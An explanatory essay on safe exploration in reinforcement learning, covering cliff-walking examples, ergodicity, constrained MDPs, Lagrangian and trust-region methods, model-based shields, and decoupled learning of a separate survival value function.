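# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning and the Separate Learning of Environmental Hazards

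## Why is it dangerous for an agent to learn by trial?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Programs reached superhuman play in Go this way. As Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), simulators made most of the early successes possible, because mistakes in a simulator have no real consequences. Mistakes do have real consequences when a robot learns on the job or a controller learns on a live power grid. Safe exploration is learning by trial while keeping harm within a stated limit, during learning as well as afterwards. In one approach, decoupled learning, the agent learns what is dangerous in its surroundings separately from how to do its task. The component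 that learns the dangers can then stay in place when the task changes.

### A robot beside a cliff

In a simple example, a robot on a grid four squares deep and twelve wide starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. The robot is the agent, and everything around it is the environment. The agent's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves of one square up, down, left or right. After each move it receives a reward of −1 for an ordinary step, so that longer routes score lower, or −100 for going over the edge. An episode is one run from the start to either the goal or the bottom of the cliff.

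The agent aims to maximise its total reward, usually with discounting. A reward $k$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall with a reward of −100 counts as about −90 if it is ten steps ahead.

The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each square. To compare actions, it can use an action-value function, or Q-function, written $Q(s,a)$, which gives the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy. When the robot is right beside the edge and five moves from the goal, moving right is worth −5 and moving up, away from the edge, is worth −7, assuming no discounting and the shortest route afterwards. Moving down, over the edge, is worth −100. Once the robot knows these values, it has nothing left to learn about this square, since it only has to pick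 the action with the highest value.

At the start, of course, it has none of them. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the square where the robot landed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The update changes only the estimate for the action the robot just took. In a plain table of estimates, the entry for stepping off the cliff therefore keeps its arbitrary starting value until the robot steps off the cliff.

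### Why exploration leads over the edge

A robot that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may settle on the first route that works and never find a shorter one. To explore, it must sometimes take actions that do not look best. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy exploration, has the robot pick a random action on a fixed share of moves, say one in ten. With four possible directions, each move made beside the edge then carries a 2.5 percent chance of a random step over it. Over ten such moves, the chance of a fall is about 22 percent. Q-learning increases the risk because it estimates the value of each move as if the robot will always take the best action afterwards. It therefore favours the short route along the edge, where a random step does the most damage.

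Optimistic exploration gives the robot a reason to step off the cliff. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a well-known algorithm, R-MAX, that adds a bonus to every transition the agent does not yet know well. The bonus equals the largest reward available anywhere in the problem, and the step off the cliff gets it because it is one of these unfamiliar transitions. A milder version of this happens without a bonus. If every estimate starts at zero and every ordinary step has a reward of −1, the actions the robot has tried soon have negative estimates, so the one it has never tried, still at zero, looks best.

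*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem in a form that much later work refers back to. It lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents, and classes it with the failures that can occur even when the designer has specified the correct objective. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A bad experiment in an Atari game can do only limited harm, but in the real world a badly chosen action may destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. Neither epsilon-greedy exploration nor R-MAX has any mechanism for avoiding such actions.

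Amodei and colleagues also thought that exploration strategies that stick to one course of action for many steps could do more harm than random moves. Such strategies are used because a robot that moves at random seldom gets far from its usual path. They offered no experiment, but the cliff example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose the floor is larger and the robot's usual route runs five moves from the edge. To fall, an epsilon-greedy robot would need to take five random steps in a row toward the edge, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred million. A robot that explores by repeatedly moving down would fall after five moves.

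### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The agent can recover from a mistake in the Atari game but not from falling off the cliff. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In such an environment, as Moldovan and Abbeel informally put it, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

Much of learning theory assumes ergodicity (that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other) because the proofs need it. Exploration algorithms with guarantees mostly work by steering the agent towards states it has rarely visited, until it has seen enough of everything to act well. The guarantees require that the agent can come back and try again. A single state with no exit is enough to break them, since an agent that enters it learns nothing more about the rest of the world. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that authors presented ergodicity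 as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting problems. Their robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same objection, that much of the field "assumes away the problem", and proves how poor a learner's prospects are without the assumption. The assumption is easy to satisfy in simulation, where the program can put a fallen robot back at the start, but a real robot that falls off a ledge cannot be reset this way.

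Averages can conceal the danger of learning by trial. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1 percent chance of permanently destroying the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so a learner that compares trips picks the direct route. But a robot that keeps choosing it will almost surely be destroyed, after a hundred trips on average, and its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points. By the 23rd trip, the safe route already has the higher average running total.

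Definitions of ergodicity vary in strictness. Baumann and colleagues report one that requires every fixed deterministic policy to settle into a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting. A floor fails this test if a fixed policy can keep the robot standing still in whichever of two corners it reaches, even though the robot could leave either corner under a different policy. The looser definition is more useful for safety because it concerns whether a way back exists.

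Moldovan and Abbeel turned that idea into a definition of safety. A policy is safe at level $\delta$ if, when the operator recalls the robot at a random moment, a return policy brings it home with probability at least $\delta$. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They also constructed a case in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but act differently afterward. On their view, safety is a property of policies, and a list of forbidden states may not be enough to ensure it.

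Ray and colleagues think reversibility is the wrong test because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as a kitchen robot cracking eggs, along with bad ones. They propose instead to state separately what counts as harm and limit it.

### Safe afterwards, or safe all along

A robot that goes over a cliff a thousand times in its first month and never again has learned a safe policy through unsafe training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, observed that much recent research had produced policies that are safe after training, while safety during training remained an open problem. Ray and colleagues measure the two separately, by checking whether the final policy stays within the cost limit and by reporting the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training.

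The cost rate does not distinguish scattered costly steps from consecutive ones. A robot that makes a hundred separate missteps near the edge over its training has the same cost rate as one that spends a hundred steps there in a single stretch. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes also measuring the length of the longest unbroken run of costly steps.

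Researchers now usually allow an agent to perform poorly while it learns but require it to stay within the safety limit in every training episode, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The usual way to write such a limit down is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The constrained version adds a cost $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a budget $d$. The problem is then

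$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average and $J_c(\pi)$ is the total discounted cost. For the cliff robot, the −1 per step stays in the reward and the fall moves into the cost, as 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else.

This is only one way of setting the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven in common use, and three of them cover most of what people mean by "safe":

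- Expected cost within a budget: $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \gamma^h c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le d$.
- Failure probability below a threshold: the chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode is at most $\delta$.
- No violation ever: at every step the cost stays within its limit with probability 1.

Ignoring discounting, an expected-cost limit of 0.01 crashes per episode permits about 100 crashes in 10,000 episodes. If a crash ends the episode, a limit of 0.01 on the probability of failure per episode is equivalent. A rule against any violation permits no crashes. To have a 99 percent chance of completing all 10,000 episodes without a crash, an agent needs a failure probability of about one in a million per episode, and confirming that figure by counting crashes would take millions of episodes.

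Expected cost and failure probability can differ when an episode can contain several violations. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step the robot takes with a wheel over the edge. If the robot takes a hundred such steps in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others, its failure probability is 0.01 but its expected cost is 1, a hundred times the budget. With these costs, the failure probability (the chance of at least one unsafe step) never exceeds the expected cost (the expected number of unsafe steps). Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two formulations.

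*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the connection to turn a limit on failure probability into a limit on cost, which ordinary algorithms can handle. For an episode of $T+1$ steps, it assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe state, so the total cost is the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$. If the expected total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe states is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of failure. With discounting, the guarantee holds only up to a small error. The converse does not hold, since the robot with the rare hundred-step lapses meets the probability threshold but fails the cost limit.

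A toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much a limit on expected damage can differ from a firm limit. Each time the agent goes left, it gains one unit of reward and suffers one unit of damage. Going right ends the episode. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy always goes left five times and then right. If the limit of five applies only to average damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Both policies earn five units of reward on average, but under the averaged limit a sixth of the episodes involve no damage, a third involve more than five units, and about one in forty involves twenty or more.

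A firm limit has a drawback too, since it can exclude nearly every policy. As Moldovan and Abbeel remark about guaranteed return, in most environments some very unlucky sequence of events has a small but nonzero chance of breaking the system. This may be part of why the expected-cost version is so common. Wendl and colleagues also use that version in their problem. A learner that stays within a budget of 0.01 in every one of its 10,000 training episodes is safe by their definition, but it may still go over the cliff about a hundred times.

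### Where knowledge of danger can come from

Whichever limit applies, the agent has to predict how harmful an action will be before taking it, which raises the same difficulty as the table of estimates. A robot that has never fallen has no data on falling, and the better it avoids danger, the less it learns about it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) demonstrated this problem on a two-dimensional navigation task. The comparison methods had to visit an unsafe state before they could ask a person to label it. They tended not to visit such states in training, so they never learned about them, and the agent crashed frequently afterwards. The method under test asked people about hypothetical behaviour instead, and it classified every unsafe state correctly without having visited any.

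To learn about a danger it has not met, an agent must therefore use another source. It can draw on past accidents, its own or another machine's, or on a simulator, provided the simulated hazards are where the real ones are. Designers can also write rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Finally, the agent can rely on similarity between situations, treating a drop it has never seen like one it has. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this more or less indispensable, because without some link between the places an agent has visited and those it has not, it could learn nothing about a place before going there.

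Amodei and colleagues note that it takes little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. A person watching the agent could supply this kind of knowledge. But an exploring agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to check every action, so it has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about. To do that, it already needs some idea of where the danger lies.

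## Why not write safety into the reward or into fixed rules?

The agent might not need a separate component for hazards if the designer could write the danger into the reward, as the −100 for the cliff did. The designer could also set a limit on cost or add a rule that blocks dangerous actions. Each method works under some conditions, but they differ in what the designer must supply and in how much harm the agent does before they take effect.

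### Penalties in the reward

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each trip on a shortcut, except that 5 percent of these trips end in a crash and earn nothing. A trip on a safe road always earns 8. The shortcut averages 9.5 points, so a robot that maximises reward takes it. If the designer subtracts a penalty $p$ for each crash, the average falls to $9.5 - 0.05p$, and the safe road is better only when $p$ is above 30.

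To calculate the threshold of 30, the designer needs to know the crash rate, which the robot was supposed to learn. If the true rate is 1 percent, the threshold is 190. The threshold also depends on the reward for a successful shortcut trip. If that reward rises to 12 points, the threshold rises from 30 to 68, and a penalty of 40 no longer keeps the robot on the safe road, even though the danger of the shortcut hasn't changed.

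Setting the penalty very high does not solve this. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With the penalty multiplied by 1, the robot ran its circle and accumulated enormous penalties, but when they raised the multiplier to 5, it avoided the penalties and never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety.

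Even with the right penalty, the robot has to crash to learn that the shortcut carries a 5 percent risk. Like the robot beside the cliff, it learns nothing about the penalty until its first crash, which comes after 20 trips on average. If the penalty is just above the threshold, the robot needs far more trips to learn which road is better. With a penalty of 31, the two roads differ by an average of 0.05 points per trip, while a crash leaves the robot 41 points worse off than a good trip. The robot would need roughly 32,000 trips on the shortcut, including 1,600 crashes, before the random error in its average score was as small as the difference between the roads. A larger penalty reduces the number of crashes needed, but the robot still has to crash at least once.

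### Penalties that adjust themselves

A designer who cannot choose the right penalty may still know what crash rate is acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, explains constrained reinforcement learning this way: the designer picks the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine for a collision until the car meets it. The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and after each batch of experience the algorithm corrects the multiplier:

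$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,[J_c(\pi) - d]\right)$$

As before, $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's cost and $d$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The fine rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the two-road example, suppose the limit is one crash per hundred trips, the algorithm updates the fine $\lambda$ every hundred trips, and $\alpha$ is 10. Suppose also that the robot always picks the better road for the current fine. The fine starts at zero, so the robot takes the shortcut and crashes on 5 percent of trips, which is 0.04 over the limit. Each update raises the fine by 0.4, so it reaches 30 after 75 updates. By then the robot has crashed about 375 times, while the limit allowed 75 crashes. The fine then stays around 30, because one batch on the shortcut raises it by 0.4 and four batches on the safe road bring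 it back down. The long-run crash rate is exactly one in a hundred, although every batch on the shortcut breaks the limit. The algorithm found the threshold without the designer knowing the crash rate, but only after hundreds of crashes.

A larger $\alpha$ would shorten the first phase but widen the later swings. Another option is to start with a high fine. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 for a simple robot, the robot stayed within the limit but lost much of its reward. They also saw the fine lag when behaviour changed quickly. The four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its costs rose faster than the fine.

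Their own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), works out a new multiplier from scratch at every update. The difficulty is to predict what a new policy will cost from data that the current policy collected. Such a prediction is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly, so CPO searches within a trust region, a set of policies close to the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A_r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)] \le d, \quad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

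The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward an action brings compared with the current policy's average in that state, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost. The averages use states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose. $D$ measures how much the two policies' action choices differ.

Achiam and colleagues proved that after such an update the cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

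where $\epsilon$ is the largest extra cost, in any single state, that the new policy's actions bring on average. This is weak protection taken as a number. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it permits an overshoot of about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The working algorithm therefore has further safeguards. If the policy has gone too far over the limit, the next update does nothing but reduce cost. In most of the experiments the algorithm also charged the agent for the probability, according to a learned model, of entering an unsafe state soon. With these additions CPO held costs close to the limit on every task, while the method with the slowly adjusting multiplier often overshot or undershot.

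### What the benchmarks found

Two years later, experiments in Safety Gym reversed this result. In its 18 benchmark environments, simulated robots crossed cluttered floors, and the layout changed randomly every episode so that the robots could not memorise a route. Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's lead author, found that CPO did poorly compared with standard algorithms using a Lagrange multiplier. OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better", and thought the hardest environments might be beyond the techniques of the time. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor that many later comparisons use.

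In June 2026, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues published a larger comparison, *CRAX*. They trained seven safety methods, and one algorithm that ignores costs, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They called a final policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. For each of five methods, the table gives the number of tasks, out of eight, on which the final policy was safe. The last column gives the number of the 24 combinations of task and level in which the method was safe and also earned the highest reward.

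| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| FOCOPS (trust region) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| P3O (penalty that grows after violations) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

A fixed penalty worked well on the easy tasks but badly on the others, where a single penalty setting was less likely to work. The multiplier produced a safe final policy in 23 of 24 cases, but it rarely achieved the highest reward.

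Violations were worse during training, which Tomilin and colleagues measured for four methods at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but also broke the cost limit most on every task but one. In a task where a humanoid had to run below a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the cost budget itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the cost limit at some point while learning that task, although all four satisfied it at the end. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned to run. On two of the navigation tasks, every method broke the limit noticeably. According to the benchmark paper, this happened because the agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them".

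Violations also persist in other recent comparisons, but the method with the fewest varies. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the methods it tested could not settle on a consistently safe policy because they oscillated near the limit. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrangian method had the most violations on a one-legged hopping robot. In a *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) operations problem with limits on stock levels and equipment use, CPO and one Lagrangian method cut stock violations quickly, while a different Lagrangian method kept the highest rate. The choice between a multiplier and a trust region probably matters less than the task and the rest of the learning algorithm.

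The great practical advantage of constrained methods is that they need no model of the environment, only a cost signal and a limit. The same algorithm can train a point on a plane or a humanoid with 17 joint controls and 376 sensor readings. But Tomilin and colleagues found that agents learning from camera images earned less reward and kept to the limit less reliably. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, including the algorithm that ignored safety, so the constraint was not the only obstacle.

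Someone must also write the cost function. Ray and colleagues report the objection that specifying what people want remains a problem, which constraints merely move from the reward to the cost. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs.

### Shields computed from a model

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training from a formal specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The model can omit details, but it must include every possible behavior of the environment that matters for safety.

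One of their examples is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second. When the inlet valve is open, water flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save heating energy, and nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The safety rules, however, are easy to write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

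$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100)$$

$$G\big((\text{closed} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

$G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The second formula requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more steps, and a matching formula covers closing.

The computation treats safety as a game between the controller and the environment. A position consists of the water level and the time since the valve last changed. The environment can choose any flow that the model allows, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The algorithm starts with all positions that break no rule. It removes every position from which the environment can force a violation at the next step, whatever the controller does. It then removes every position from which the environment can force the game into a removed position,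 and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. From every remaining position, the controller has at least one action that is certain to keep the game within the remaining set. The shield permits all such actions and no others.

For the tank, the game has 602 positions, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can arrive while none leave, so opening it at 93 litres leads to 99 at most, but opening it at 94 could lead to 100. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, since 3 could drain away before it can reopen. It blocks these actions several steps before any rule is broken, just as a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge.

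The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let the agent propose an action and replace it with a safe one if necessary. If the shield replaces an action, the designer can penalise the agent for the rejected proposal or credit the proposal with the reward the safe action earned. With either method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

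Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the specification and block an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation. In their experiments, a simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On a grid with bombs and walls, a robot with a shield reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot with large penalties did not. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster because they spent no time on actions that end badly. Computing the shields for the grid and the car took two seconds or less.

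The guarantee depends on the model, and would no longer hold if a burst pipe delivered 3 litres per second into the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. Recent software makes the model easier to obtain, but only in simulation, because it generates the model from the environment's own code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simulated slippery cliff above lava, for which a single function call generates the model. A program then computes the shield once, before training.

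Safety filters compare well with constrained learning when a good filter is available. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium. Task performance matched or beat that of constrained methods, provided the filters were permissive enough. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a standard learner broke the constraints in 4.6 percent of its training episodes, while a learner behind a shield that plans several steps ahead broke them in none.

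### A verified shield that works from images

The shield for the water tank reads the water level directly. A robot usually has only a camera, and even a correct proof can't guarantee safety if the robot misreads the image. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) separated hazard detection from the safety check. An object detector finds the hazards in the image and reports their positions. A monitor, which the designers proved correct with a theorem prover, uses those positions to check whether an action is safe. If it isn't, the system picks a random safe action instead. The learner still receives the whole image, so the detector can ignore objects that matter only for reward.

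For a robot driving straight at an obstacle, the monitor's condition amounts to

$$g - \epsilon > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B},$$

where $g$ is the measured gap, $\epsilon$ allows for error in the measured positions, $v$ is the speed, $a$ is the proposed acceleration, $T$ is the time until the next decision, and $B$ is the braking power. The right-hand side is the distance the robot covers before it can decide again, plus the distance it then needs to stop. Take a robot moving at 2 metres per second that decides every half second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. With a gap of 2.5 metres and an error allowance of 0.1, it may keep its speed, which requires 2 metres, but it may not accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, which requires about 2.7.

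In four simulated environments, an unshielded learner took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, and the shielded learner took none. The shielded learner matched the other's reward in a simple collecting game and scored far higher in a cruise-control task (967 against 529). Neither learner did well in the other two environments. In one of these, hitting an obstacle scattered new objects that the agent could collect for reward. A learner might gain more reward by crashing, but the shield blocks the collision regardless of the reward.

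The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The detector's error never exceeds a known bound.
- The robot starts in a safe state, and a safe action always remains after any sequence of safe ones.
- The equations for how the robot and the hazards move are correct.
- The description of how the controller can act is correct.

Hunt and colleagues consider these assumptions mild for most practical systems. That seems right for cruise control, where engineers know the physics and the hazard is the car in front, but less so for a household robot. The paper's detector learned each type of hazard from a single picture that the designers supplied, pasted onto backgrounds in many positions, so it would not be trained to recognize a type they hadn't thought to include.

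### A shield from a learned model

If no one can write down the equations, the agent might learn them. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes a system called SPICE that does this. The designer still specifies which states are unsafe, and the system learns from data how actions lead to them.

The weakest precondition of a calculation is the least demanding condition on its inputs that guarantees a desired result. If the calculation adds 1 to $x$ and the result must be above 0, the weakest precondition is $x > -1$. SPICE treats its learned model as the calculation and works backwards from "the next few states are all safe" to a condition on the actions.

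In the paper's example, a car has a speed limit of 1 and a current speed of 0.9. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, plus an unpredictable error of up to 0.01 in either direction. Looking two steps ahead and assuming the worst errors, the car stays within the limit if

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1.$$

If the car cannot brake, neither acceleration can be negative, and $a_0$ can be at most 0.8. When the policy outputs an acceleration of 1, SPICE replaces it with 0.8, the closest action that satisfies both conditions.

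SPICE's model is a neural network, which is too complicated for this calculation, so SPICE approximates it with a linear model that is accurate near the current state. It gathers new data with the shield active, refits the neural network and repeats. If the network is accurate at each step with probability at least $1-\delta_M$, and the linear approximation holds, the agent is still safe after $i$ steps within the planning horizon with probability at least $(1-\delta_M)^i$. With a 1 percent chance of model error at each step, this lower bound is about 95 percent after five steps. The proof for the water tank instead assumes that the model is correct.

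Anderson and colleagues counted violations during training on ten control problems. On average, CPO had about nine and a half times as many as SPICE. A version of their system with a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later on, had nearly four times as many as SPICE. The results varied widely between problems. On one obstacle course, CPO had 708 violations, the safety critic version had 124 and SPICE had 2. On another, CPO had 5,592, the safety critic version had 1,773 and SPICE had 1,861.

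The critic had fewer violations than SPICE on three of the ten problems. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because the linear approximation introduces errors and because SPICE looks only a few steps ahead, whereas a critic can learn to recognise actions that lead to trouble much later. SPICE's first policy also acts at random without a shield, because there is no model yet to check it against. They propose starting from a cautious model and refining it as data arrives, which would again require some prior knowledge of the dangers.

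## How can the dangers of a place be learned apart from the task?

A robot that learns from a single reward has a single value for each action. A low value for one of the cliff robot's moves could mean either that the move leads over the edge or that it merely leads away from the goal. When someone moves the goal, the robot has to revise all its values, including the ones that kept it away from the edge.

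*Decoupled Learning of Environment Characteristics for Safe Exploration* (Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues, 2017) proposes learning the dangers of a place separately from the task. Its motivating example is a warehouse that uses autonomous drones. Many drones crash during training, and the owner would not want to lose another batch whenever the objective changes.

### Two value functions instead of one

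Their method splits the reward into $R_\varepsilon$, for what the environment does to the agent, and $R_i$, for progress on task $i$. The agent learns one Q-function from each reward and adds them to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_\varepsilon(s,a) + Q_i(s,a)$$

Van Molle and colleagues call $Q_\varepsilon$ the survival function. When the task changes, the agent keeps this function unchanged and learns only a new task function $Q_i$. When the agent explores, it picks its random moves only from the actions that the survival function rates as safe.

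They illustrate the split with the cliff, sending negative rewards to the survival function and positive rewards to the task function. Suppose a fall gives −100, reaching the goal gives 10, an ordinary step gives nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. For a robot right beside the edge and five moves from the goal, the values are:

| Move | Survival | Task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
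| Up | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Left | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Down | −100 | 0 | −100 |

If the goal moves to the top left corner, the task column changes and the survival column stays the same. While the robot learns the new route, its random moves beside the edge go only right, up or left, so the 2.5 percent chance of a random step over the edge drops to zero, as long as the survival values are correct.

In a plain table, learning those values takes at least eleven falls, one from each of the ten squares above the cliff and one from the start square, which has the cliff on its right. The robot still has no experience of stepping left from the old goal into the cliff, because every episode that reached that square ended there. This matters once the goal is elsewhere and the old goal becomes an ordinary square. A neural network may predict the danger of that step if it has learned what a cliff looks like.

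### The experiment

Van Molle and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent started each episode on a random square, and every other square held an obstacle with probability 0.15 or a collectible with probability 0.05. Collectibles came in two colours, one to gather in the first task and the other in the second. Each collectible of the right colour gave a reward of +1, and a new one then appeared elsewhere. Hitting an obstacle gave a reward of -1 and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 50 steps. An agent that moved blindly onto ten new squares would have about a 20 percent chance of surviving.

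After training an agent on the first task, they compared three ways of learning the second:

- Naive learning started again with a new network. Its moves were all random at first, and the random share fell gradually to 10 percent.
- Transfer learning continued with the network from the first task and always took the action with the highest value.
- Decoupled learning kept the survival network, started a new task network, and took its random moves from the safe subset.

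Training lasted 60,000 episodes, and the results are averages over nine random seeds. The decoupled agent converged as fast as the transfer agent, though with higher variance, while the naive agent did not converge in that time. The decoupled agent also survived longer, so it had more steps to collect items and earned more per episode. Van Molle and colleagues published these results as curves without crash counts, so it is hard to judge how much safer the decoupled agent was.

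It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from splitting the value function, because the three agents explored differently and began the second task with different past experience. The naive agent had random experiences, the transfer agent had experiences from the first task, and the decoupled agent used its survival network to generate new ones. A transfer agent with the decoupled agent's filter on its exploration might have done as well.

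The obstacles followed the same rules in both tasks. Their positions changed every episode, so the survival network could not memorise a map, but it never encountered a new kind of obstacle. The agent also learned the first task by crashing, with nothing to prevent the crashes, so the method can reduce crashes only in the second task and later ones.

Van Molle and colleagues do not specify how low an action's survival value must be for it to count as unsafe. Their filter applies only to random moves. On other moves, the agent follows the sum of the survival and task values. A new task network outputs arbitrary values at first, so a large enough error could outweigh the −1 for a crash.

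### When the sum is wrong

The idea of adding Q-functions dates back at least to Russell and Zimdars (2003), who described an agent made of several learners, each with its own reward, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A central arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. They showed that this gives the best overall policy if each learner uses the Sarsa algorithm, but not if each uses Q-learning.

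Where Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in the cliff example, Sarsa learns a route further from the edge than Q-learning does, because its values account for the random steps.

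For sums, what matters is whether the parts assume the same future. If the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$, its expected total reward is the expected environment reward plus the expected task reward:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi_\varepsilon(s,a) + Q^\pi_i(s,a)$$

This holds only when $\pi$ is the same in all three places. Separate Q-learning learns the survival function as if the agent will behave as cautiously as possible from now on, and the task function as if it will pursue the task regardless of danger, but the agent cannot do both.

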